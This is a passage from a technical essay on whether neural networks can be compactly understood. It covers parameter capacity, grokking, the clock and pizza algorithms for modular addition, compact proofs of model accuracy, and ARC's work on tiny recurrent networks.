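*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the plausible range at 2 to 4 bits per parameter and works backward from it to estimate the parameter counts that some developers keep secret. But the number of bits per parameter varies between models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to another family of small transformers (Llama 2 is also a transformer) and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. At that rate, Llama 2 13B would hold only 10 billion bits.

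Microgpt's code is about 80,000 bits if its lines average 50 characters. A person taking in 10 bits per second would need a little over two hours for the code and about 82 years for 26 billion bits.

These measurements are of capacity, and nobody has measured how much Llama 2 13B actually holds. There are reasons to think it holds less. Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixing seven parts of useless text with one part of useful text cut the storage of useful facts by a factor of 20 when each fact appeared 100 times in training. They also found that the Llama architecture stores such facts about 1.3 times less efficiently than GPT-2's, because its MLP layers multiply two lists together. The measurements also leave out general skills. A model that has learned to add can answer sums that weren't in its training data, and no one knows how many bits that ability takes up.

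Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 2 13B has room for only one bit for every 43 tokens of its training text, so it can't have memorised more than a tiny fraction of that text. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise individual texts until they run out of capacity. With more data, they memorise less about each text and begin to learn patterns that many texts share. This is mildly encouraging for comprehending a large model, because a pattern that applies to millions of sentences is more likely to have a short description than a collection of separate facts.

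### Code, data and random seed

In one sense, the parameters already have a short description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of numbers is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Morris and colleagues also use a relative version, in which the program may consult another string. In general, nobody can calculate either quantity exactly, but the length of any working program is an upper limit.

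The training program computes the parameters from the training data. Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters, but computers generate these from an initial number called a seed. Karpathy's source file for *microgpt* sets the seed to 42, so anyone who runs it on the same names, with the same version of Python, should get the same 4,192 parameters. The complexity of the parameters relative to the training data is therefore at most a few kilobytes. The same reasoning applies to Llama 2 13B, although large runs are harder to repeat exactly because thousands of chips add numbers in varying order, which affects the rounding.

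The description is short only for someone who already has the training data. With a vocabulary of 32,000, each token takes about 15 bits, so Llama 2's 2 trillion training tokens take up about 30 trillion bits, more than 140 times the size of Llama 2's file.

Even someone who had the data would have to run the training to find out anything about a particular parameter from the description. Computing the gradients takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on one token takes about three times as long as predicting one. At one step per second, training Llama 2 13B by hand would take about 2.4 quadrillion years. The person would end up with the same 13 billion numbers that anyone can download, and would be no closer to knowing why the model prefers "big".

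A proof shows what the formula for π computes, but we have no similar proof for the function that the training program produces. From the program, we know only that the final parameters resulted from many small steps, each meant to reduce the loss.

*What Does It Mean to Understand?* (Ierusalem and Senin, 2019), a reply to Lillicrap and Kording, argues that understanding a neural network's code isn't the same as understanding the network, just as describing a brain in terms of physics isn't the same as understanding the brain. Ierusalem and Senin also deny that compactness is what makes code easy to understand. They claim that if a model had 1,000 weights and 10,000 lines of code, people would still understand the code better than the weights. A programmer who makes a mistake can trace its effects from the individual line up to the behaviour of the whole program, because they know every level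 in between. Someone who chooses a bad architecture for a network often can't say why it is bad or what it will affect.

This seems right about code. Software engineers work with programs of millions of lines. It helps that each part has a purpose someone can state, and that the purposes of small parts explain the purposes of bigger ones. If Ierusalem and Senin are right, an account of Llama 2 could be very long and still comprehensible, provided its levels connect in this way. But their standard for understanding is too strict. They require a description at every possible level of abstraction, with nothing unexplained between the levels, and it isn't clear that anyone understands anything that well.

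### Explaining a model through its development

If the training program doesn't explain the final model, it might help to study the training itself. Naomi Saphra, in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), criticises researchers who study only the finished model. She thinks explanations of trained models are often like the belief, held by Europeans for centuries, that birds felt honoured to raise a cuckoo's chick. The belief fitted what people saw, and they recognised that the host was being tricked only after they understood how cuckoos had evolved.

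A network may contain vestigial features, which were useful early in training but now do nothing, like the human tailbone. A researcher who finds one in the finished model might mistake it for an important part of the mechanism. Saphra also discusses the finding that words which belong together grammatically, such as "football" and "match", have similar internal representations. This might show that the model has learned grammar, or only that the two words often occur together. She considers the first explanation more credible for some models because they learn short local phrases first and pick up longer dependencies more easily when these build on familiar phrases.

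Saphra proposes that researchers repeat their analysis on several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. She did this in her own work, after she and her coauthors found that text classifiers trained with different random seeds fell into clusters that generalised differently. The models in the worse cluster might just have been slower to learn. The checkpoints showed that some models did move to the better cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it. Saphra concedes that observing training can't establish causes without interventions, and that some simple claims about a model don't require its history.

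Researchers now call this approach developmental interpretability. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, it asks which stages come before a given mechanism and whether abilities appear in sudden transitions. One of its main tools is the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how complex a solution is. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, define it like this:

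λ = −lim log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)], as ε approaches 0

V(ε) is the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the trained model's loss. If a model has a single parameter w and a loss of w², the settings with a loss below ε lie between −√ε and √ε. Halving ε shrinks this range by a factor of √2, so λ is ½. Adding a second parameter that doesn't affect the loss leaves λ at ½. In a simple model where every parameter matters independently, λ is half the number of parameters, but in a neural network it can be much smaller. λ is therefore a better guide to a network's complexity than the parameter count, although it doesn't show what the network computes.

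Wang and Murfet used these methods to change what a network learns. In a 3-million-parameter language model, they measured which training tokens most affected the circuit that continues repeated sequences (if "Anna Kowalska" appears once, the circuit helps the model predict "Kowalska" after the next "Anna"). Making these tokens count more in training made the circuit form earlier, and making them count less delayed or prevented it. This is a step towards Lillicrap and Kording's test, since the researchers chose a structure and obtained it, but they still needed training to produce the weights.

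Influence functions connect the finished model to its data more directly, by estimating how the model's output would change if a particular training example had counted slightly more. For the sentence about the trophy, they might produce a list of training texts that made "big" more likely. That list would explain well where the model learned this, but it wouldn't describe the model's computation.

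Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) provide the broadest recent evidence about development in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They examined 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including two architectures that aren't transformers. They compared the probabilities each checkpoint assigned to words in ordinary sentences outside the training data with three simple measures. The first was how common the word is. The second was its n-gram probability, which is based on how often the word follows the preceding one to four words in the training text, as "tea" often follows "a cup of". The third was how similar the word's meaning is to that of the words before it.

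All the models went through the same phases. Their predictions first came to resemble plain word frequencies, then statistics about pairs of words, then statistics about longer and longer sequences, while the resemblance to the simpler statistics faded. The three measures together explained up to 98 percent of the variance in the models' predictions. That figure is a maximum, so it doesn't show that the measures explain every fully trained model this well. A measure can also correlate with a model's predictions without playing any part in how the model makes them.

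*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) found that two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo3, learned grammar before their representations of word meanings became stable. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) used an artificial language whose statistics the researchers could calculate completely, so they could say exactly what there was to learn. Nobody can do this for the text that Meta used. Early in training, the network used only pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens, and only its first layers were active. Later, its middle layers came to encode the deepest structure of the language, and the second half of the network gradually refined the prediction.

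### What the recipe predicts

People who know how a model was trained can predict some things about it very well, the best-known being its average loss. Developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses, and extend it to the size they want. A common form of the curve is L = E + A / N^α, where N is the number of parameters, E is a level below which the loss never falls, and A and α come from the fit. Developers need such predictions because, as Karpathy notes, a badly chosen setting in a large run can waste millions of dollars.

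Morris and colleagues predicted how well an attacker could tell from a model's loss on a text whether that text was in the training data. They fitted a formula to small models, then used it to choose the amount of training data that should give the attacker certain scores on larger ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Predicted score | Observed, 125 million parameters | Observed, 1.5 billion parameters |
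| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Morris and colleagues describe their predictions as generally within 1.5 points of the true score, on a scale of 100. That is generous, since the two predictions in the middle row missed by nine and four points. Still, it is impressive that a formula with three fitted constants comes this close for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that nobody had yet trained.

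These predictions concern averages over many texts. Meta might have been able to use a curve fitted to small models to predict the loss of Llama 2 13B to within a few percent before training began, but not whether the model would connect "it" with the trophy, or how. Even two networks with the same loss can use different algorithms.

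## The modular-addition network and its nearly complete explanation

Researchers have come closest to recovering a transformer's whole algorithm with a network that only does modular addition. Given two whole numbers from 0 to 112, it predicts the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 60 and 70, the sum is 130, so the right answer is 17. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

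The network receives each number as a single token, not as digits, so nothing in the input shows that 61 comes after 60. The task has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can run the network on all of them.

### Memorising first

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered grokking, in the machine-learning sense, on tasks like this. In *Grokking*, they trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of mathematical operations. Each network saw some entries of a table and had to work out the rest. In one run, the network saw half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of these entries right within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it did little better than guessing for 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to get nearly everything right.

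Smaller training sets made the delay longer. When the network was trained on only 25 to 30 percent of the entries in a table of permutations, removing another one percent lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50 percent. Of the changes to training that Power and colleagues tried, weight decay helped most. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so a parameter stays large only if it keeps reducing the loss.

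The networks failed on some tables. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even networks trained on 95 percent of the table only memorised those entries and couldn't fill in the rest.

### An algorithm made of circles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a smaller transformer on addition modulo 113 and worked out its algorithm from the weights. The network has one layer, states of 128 numbers, four attention heads and 512 neurons. It has about 226,700 parameters, so Llama 2 13B is about 57,000 times as large. At one step a second, a person could compute one of the smaller network's answers by hand in a little over three days.

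The network trained on 30 percent of the table, about 3,830 pairs, and went through all of them 40,000 times. It soon got every training pair right, but it got the other 70 percent right only after about 10,000 passes.

The algorithm treats numbers as positions on a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The frequency k is a whole number, and counting from 0 to 113 goes around the circle k times. The network stores each position as two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding two numbers means turning through one angle and then the other, and a sum that passes 113 wraps around, as on a clock.

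Because the network has the coordinates rather than the angles, it can't simply add the angles. Two trigonometric identities give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network then compares this position with the position of every possible answer c, using a third identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

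For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on the input, so the weights can store them. The result is 1 if a + b − c is a multiple of 113, and less than 1 otherwise, so the right answer always scores highest. The network does this at several frequencies and adds the results.

This is easy to check with a smaller modulus, such as 7. If a = 3 and b = 6, the sum is 9 and the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, the number 3 has the coordinates (−0.90, 0.43) and 6 has (0.62, −0.78). The first identity gives (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22, and the second gives (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) = 0.97, which are the coordinates of 2. The third identity then gives a score for each possible answer, and the same procedure at frequency 2 gives a second set of scores.

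| Answer c | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer, 2, the highest score, but the answers 1 and 3 score nearly as high because they are next to 2 on the circle. At frequency 2 they are further from it, so adding the second frequency increases the lead over them from 0.38 to 1.60.

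With modulus 113, any single frequency puts the right answer only about 0.0015 ahead of the best wrong answer, a lead that a little noise could erase. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

### Evidence from the weights

Any table of 113 rows can be written as a mixture of waves at 56 frequencies, plus a constant. A random table contains all 56, and the first clue was that the network's vocabulary table contained only six in significant amounts. The later parts of the network used five of those six, and the weights that convert neurons into scores had almost nothing outside those five.

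Nanda and colleagues also found the identities in the neurons' activations. At frequency 14, for example, one weighted sum of the neurons was about 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb). The identity requires the two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are. There are ten such sums, two for each frequency, and the identities explain 93 to 98 percent of their variance. The formula for the final scores, a weighted sum of five cosines, explains 95 percent of the variance in those scores.

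The researchers then changed parts of the network to test whether it depended on these patterns. Guessing at random among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.7.

| Change | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas at one frequency each | 0.00000025 |
| Replace the final scores with the five-cosine formula | 0.00000005 |
| Keep only the ten sums from the MLP layer | 0.00000012 |
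| Remove only the ten sums | 5.27 |

This is unusually strong evidence. Without the ten sums, the network does worse than random guessing, and it needs almost nothing else. Strangely, replacing the scores with the formula improves the network's performance. The formula leaves out parts of the trained network that seem to do a little harm. No single frequency describes another 79 neurons well.

The explanation also helped Nanda and colleagues find out why the network improved so suddenly. At each stage of training, they measured how well it performed with only the five frequencies, and how well it performed without them. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually built the circular algorithm, although its performance on new pairs hardly changed. It began to get new pairs right only after weight decay had removed most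 of what it had memorised. *Grokking* looks abrupt because the memorised answers hide the algorithm while it forms.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a later theory in which the memorising and generalising circuits compete, and weight decay favours the more efficient one. The theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising if it continues training on too little data.

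### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that they can add using a different algorithm. They called this algorithm the pizza and the one described above the clock.

The pizza algorithm starts with the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On a clock face, 1 and 5 add up to 6, as do 2 and 4, and both pairs have a midpoint in the direction of 3. The numbers 7 and 11 add up to 18, which is also 6 modulo 12, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All pairs with this sum have midpoints on the line through 3 and 9, and every other sum has its own line. The network can find the sum by identifying the line nearest to the midpoint. The areas nearest to each line look like slices of pizza.

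This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, which lies on all the lines. The score for answer c reflects the problem:

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the clock's score, and the first shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Several circles help, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, it got 33 percent of sums right. With three circles it got 91 percent right, while a clock network with three circles got every sum right.

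The clock algorithm has to multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm requires only absolute values, which an MLP layer can compute easily if its neurons turn negative numbers into zero. Zhong and colleagues built networks with a setting that controlled how much the attention could vary with the input. Below a certain value, networks with clean circles mostly learned the pizza algorithm, and above it they mostly learned the clock. In a network whose attention did not vary with the input, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75 percent for the clock formula.

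In these experiments, only 34 percent of the one-layer networks and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers met the researchers' strict standard for a circle. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain. Nanda and colleagues had found broadly consistent results with different numbers of layers and different prime moduli, so the proportion of networks with circles probably depends a lot on training.

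Two later papers argue that there is only one algorithm. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets a person recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, except 1, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a set of numbers near one another on its circle, and only the right answer is in the middle of every set.

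McCracken and colleagues also proved that a network doesn't need many frequencies. By their formula, four random frequencies have at least an even chance of putting the right answer ahead of all 112 others by more than a tenth of its score, and twelve are enough with a modulus of a million. In the networks they trained with different moduli, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

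*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that the clock does not occur naturally. The researchers downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the neurons by frequency and looked at the numbers going into each group. These numbers should form a ring if the attention part had already added the angles, but in both networks they formed a filled disc, as expected from the pizza algorithm. The researchers then trained hundreds more networks and found the two designs almost indistinguishable.

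The two papers make a good case that the networks have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought. Whether they use the same algorithm is partly a matter of definition. McCracken and colleagues regard the clock and the pizza as variants of one algorithm, like a search algorithm written with different data structures. But predicting the effect of switching off an attention head would require knowing which variant the network used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes the learned algorithm in terms of trigonometric identities.

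All sides agree that the networks use waves at a few frequencies and add up the results to get the scores. They disagree about what happens in between, even though these are probably among the most thoroughly studied small networks in the field. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues note that if small networks trained on the same data can learn unrelated mechanisms, a large language model may contain many unrelated mechanisms for the same task.

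### Proofs as a test of explanations

An explanation that accounts for 95 percent of the variance in a network's scores is hard to judge, because the missing 5 percent might be harmless noise or might matter on a few inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter test. A good explanation should make it possible to prove, in few steps, that the network has at least a certain accuracy.

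Anyone can prove a network's accuracy by running it on every input. This gives the exact figure but takes a long time and requires no understanding. Someone who knows how the network works can skip most of the inputs. If their explanation leaves something out, they have to assume the missing part behaves as badly as possible, so a poor explanation leads to a low guaranteed accuracy.

Gross and colleagues tried this on networks that take four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 of them, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to an average accuracy of 99.92 percent. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so if the input is 12, 50, 31 and 47, 50 gets about 40 times as much attention as 47.

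The network has 16.8 million possible inputs. To avoid running them all, the researchers proved that the network gets an input right if it gets certain simpler inputs right, each with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation, such as the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
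| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern of attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replace parts of the network with simple approximations | 2 million | 28.3% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The guarantees from later proofs get worse quickly. The networks' accuracy doesn't change, so the drop shows how much the simplified descriptions leave out. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee also tended to be better for networks that more closely matched the simple description of attention, as we'd expect if the test measures faithfulness.

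The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. When a researcher replaces several matrices with simpler versions, each version is slightly wrong. Most of these errors cancel or stay small when the network multiplies the matrices together, but a proof has to show this, and the only way the researchers found to check it was to do the full multiplication, which makes the proof long again. When they assumed the worst case instead, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

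Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, a researcher could understand everything important about a network and still fail their test. The problem is presumably far worse in Llama 2 13B, where errors can pass through 80 attention and MLP parts. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens instead of proofs. Surprise accounting, a related way of scoring explanations, doesn't require a proof either.

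### The missing MLP layer

Nanda and colleagues described what goes into the MLP layer of the addition network and what comes out, but not how the layer turns one into the other. Zhong and colleagues checked its behaviour by trying every input. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) thought this wasn't an explanation, and worked out what the neurons do in a pizza network.

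The midpoint in the pizza algorithm lies at half the angle of the sum, so the MLP layer has to double the angle. Yip and colleagues found that it does this by approximating an integral, the area under a curve. The integral is:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

Here φ runs once round the circle, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs, apart from the pizza's extra factor. Adding up thin rectangles gives an estimate of the area under a curve, and each neuron acts as one rectangle. Each neuron shifts its input by its own angle φ, and its output weights are shifted by almost exactly 2φ, as the formula requires. The angles are spread fairly evenly round the circle, so the rectangles cover the whole curve.

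In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the neurons' sum differed from the true integral by 3 to 5 percent. Without checking every input, however, they could prove only that the error was below 48 to 70 percent, depending on the frequency. They say the bound is this loose because they don't completely understand the integration. Neighbouring rectangles that are too wide or too narrow partly compensate for each other, and the researchers had no quick way to calculate how much.

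They trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, each neuron's main frequency was the same in its input and output weights, and 78 of those 100 had the doubled shift at all their frequencies. The explanation therefore fits many of the networks, but a good number don't match it fully.

Yip and colleagues also found that the clock formula explained 98 percent of the variance in their network's scores, while the pizza formula explained only 86 percent, even though it was a pizza network. Most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, which largely corrects the pizza's weakness with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The network's scores therefore look like a clock's, and someone who looked only at them would have picked the wrong algorithm.

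### Why addition has a short explanation

Anyone who can add can predict the addition network's answers, but the explanation shows how the network computes them, and it is short enough to learn in an afternoon. This is about as close as anyone has come to grokking a transformer in Heinlein's sense.

Addition's short rule helps make the network explainable but doesn't guarantee it. The formula x³ + xy² + y is also short, and the networks that Power and colleagues trained on it only memorised the table. Nanda and colleagues' own network had memorised its training pairs after 1,400 passes. Explaining its answers then would have required something like a list of 3,830 sums, although it had the same number of parameters as it did later. The parameters became compressible only because further training, with weight decay, replaced most of the list with a rule.

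Late generalisation alone doesn't show that a network has found such a rule. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the same delay in networks trained on images, language and molecules. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it even in linear regression, which just fits a weighted sum, in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*.

If Lillicrap and Kording are right that most of what a language model learns is arbitrary detail about the world, a rule can't replace most of its list. Some parts of the model may still work like the addition network, particularly those that do something regular, such as copying a name from earlier in the text, but even these would be harder to find. Nanda and colleagues knew the right answer to every input, could test all 12,769 of them, and were looking for a kind of mathematics that people had already worked out, whereas nobody has a rule for which token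 should come next in a web page.

The addition network also had just one task and one circuit. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis still took a great deal of manual work, and that researchers will probably have to automate it for larger models.

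## Networks of 10, 32 and 432 parameters

The addition network has about 226,700 parameters and a nearly complete explanation, but some networks hundreds of times smaller still don't have one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on making AI safe, put together a collection of small networks called *AlgZoo* (2026). Each has between 8 and 1,408 parameters and is trained on a simple task, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has put a lot of work into understanding one with 432 parameters, without success.

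The limits of human memory and speed hardly matter at this size. Someone could read all 432 parameters in about seven minutes, at one per second, and compute one of the network's answers by hand in under an hour. Someone who memorized at the pace of the memory champion Andrea Muzii could learn the parameters to three digits in about ten minutes. If the network is still hard to comprehend, that must be because of how its parameters work together.

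### Explanations as estimates

ARC suspects that researchers have neglected small networks partly because they are confused about what a full explanation is. For ARC, explaining a trained network means producing a mechanistic estimate of its loss or accuracy, which is an estimate that follows deductively from the network's structure. Running the network on random inputs and counting the right answers also gives an estimate, but it isn't mechanistic because it doesn't explain why the answers are right.

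*Competing with sampling* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the difference. Suppose an analysis of a network's structure predicts an average output of 0, but 100 test inputs all give 1. Someone who relies on sampling would change the estimate to 1. Someone making a mechanistic estimate can account for those 100 results, but has to keep the estimate at 0 for all other inputs until they find a structural reason to change it. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) states the rule as never assuming that behaviour you haven't seen is like behaviour you have. ARC admits that it has no exact definition of "mechanistic".

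A mechanistic estimate can be very bad. If a network has to pick one of ten positions, someone who has done no analysis can estimate its accuracy at 10 percent. ARC therefore scores estimates in two ways.

One is squared error against compute, which measures how close an estimate comes to the true accuracy for a given amount of arithmetic. A mechanistic method has to do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of arithmetic. If a network's accuracy is p, the expected squared error of random sampling after N runs is p(1 − p)/N. The 432-parameter network is right 95.3 percent of the time, so 10,000 runs typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points and take about 29 million multiplications. Since a single estimate can be right by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the network's parameters and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies.

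ARC conjectures that a mechanistic method can always do this if it has a good enough explanation to work from. It calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle. In its simplest form, it says that for a network M and a budget of N sample runs, there is a mechanistic estimate G with

(G − average of M)² ≤ (variance of M) / N

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of sampling. Computing G must take no more than about as long as N runs, and the explanation must not be much longer than the list of parameters. An explanation could meet these conditions by just stating the average, so the full version requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

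The argument for the principle is that if a result is too unlikely to be a coincidence, something in the network's structure must cause it, and an explanation can include that cause. This is plausible but unproven, and a proof would first need a definition of "mechanistic". If the principle is true, it would help most with rare events. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding a single case by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately with a million runs and multiply the results.

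ARC defines full understanding using its other measure, surprise accounting, which ARC researcher Hilton described in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). It adds the surprise someone meets while working out the explanation to any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. Surprise is measured in bits, so an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits. If a network gets 20 yes-or-no questions right, someone with no explanation has 20 bits of surprise. If that person then checks three yes-or-no facts about the parameters, and these imply that the network is always right, the total falls to 3 bits.

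ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network. Training that achieved as much as picking the best of 1,024 random networks would count as ten bits. Training has to make the parameters improbably well suited to the task, and a full explanation shouldn't have to rely on facts more improbable than that. Unlike the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues, such an explanation doesn't have to assume that every unexplained error is as bad as possible.

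### Two numbers and ten parameters

The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, which read the numbers one at a time and update the activations of a few neurons after each. If h is the list of activations and x is the next number, the update is:

new h = ReLU(A h + b x)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and h starts at zero. The list b has one parameter per neuron, which determines how the new number affects that neuron, and the matrix A determines how the old activations affect the new ones. After the last number, a third set of parameters, C, converts h into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. A network with d neurons that reads n numbers has d + d² + nd parameters, which is ten for two neurons and two numbers.

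The second-largest of two numbers is just the smaller one. ARC wrote down a network by hand that always finds it:

| Parameters | First neuron | Second neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b, effect of the new number | +1 | −1 |
| A, effect of the first neuron's old activation | −1 | +1 |
| A, effect of the second neuron's old activation | +1 | −1 |
| C, effect on the first position's score | +1 | −1 |
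| C, effect on the second position's score | −1 | +1 |

If the numbers are 0.5 and 1.2, the activations after the first number are 0.5 and 0. After the second number, the first neuron has −0.5 + 1.2 = 0.7, and the second gets 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, which ReLU turns into 0. The scores are 0.7 and −0.7, so the network correctly picks the first position.

The trained network has the same pattern of signs. Rescaling its neurons, which doesn't change what it computes, makes the entries of b exactly +1 and −1, but the sizes of the other parameters are different. It gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong when the inputs come from a standard normal distribution.

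To explain this error rate, ARC treated each pair of numbers (x, y) as a point on a plane. Each neuron is either on or off at each step, and the pattern of on and off neurons divides the plane into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within a wedge the pattern is fixed, so the network only computes weighted sums, and the second position's score minus the first position's is px − qy, where p and q are positive numbers that depend on the wedge. The network is right if this difference is positive when x is larger than y, and negative when y is larger.

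Four of the wedges lie entirely on one side of the diagonal line x = y, so it is enough to know which of p and q is larger. For example, in the wedge where x is positive and y is much larger than x, p is smaller than q, so px − qy is always negative. The other two wedges contain the diagonal, so the network could be right about every pair in them only if p and q were exactly equal. In the trained network they differ by about one part in 2,048.

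The network therefore changes its answer along a line tilted from the diagonal by about 1/4,096 of a radian. It is wrong about the pairs in the two slivers between this line and the diagonal, which together take up 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle has 2π radians, and normally distributed pairs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The predicted error rate is therefore 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to reach this precision, while the calculation takes a handful of operations.

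| What ARC checked | Surprise in bits |
| --- | --- |
| The signs of all ten parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of the four entries of A is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of p and q is larger in each of the four one-sided wedges | 4 |
| That p and q agree to one part in 2¹¹ in each of the two diagonal wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The rescaling adds no surprise, because it would work for any parameters. Almost no surprise is left over afterwards, because the calculation is essentially exact. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, because training probably had to make p and q almost equal. This seems reasonable, but nobody measured how many bits of optimisation the training supplied.

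### From 32 parameters to 432

The 32-parameter network has four neurons and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5 percent accuracy. Even at this size, it has too many regions for checking them one by one to count as an explanation, so ARC used the network's approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The handmade network for two numbers has such a symmetry. Reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the two neurons' final activations, so a calculation for one half of the plane also covers the other half.

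ARC estimated the 32-parameter network's accuracy in two ways, which use different symmetries and different amounts of arithmetic, and found that its estimates could roughly match sampling. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network than the ten-parameter one, but it learned enough to write a better network by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99 percent.

The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers. Checking regions is hopeless because each neuron can be on or off at each of the ten steps, giving up to 2¹⁶⁰ (about 10⁴⁸) combinations. Most of them probably never occur, but the number of regions still grows exponentially with the number of steps. At 32 bits each, the parameters take up about 14,000 bits, so training can't have put more than that many bits of optimisation into them. An explanation with even one bit of surprise for each region would far exceed this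 limit, so it wouldn't count as full understanding.

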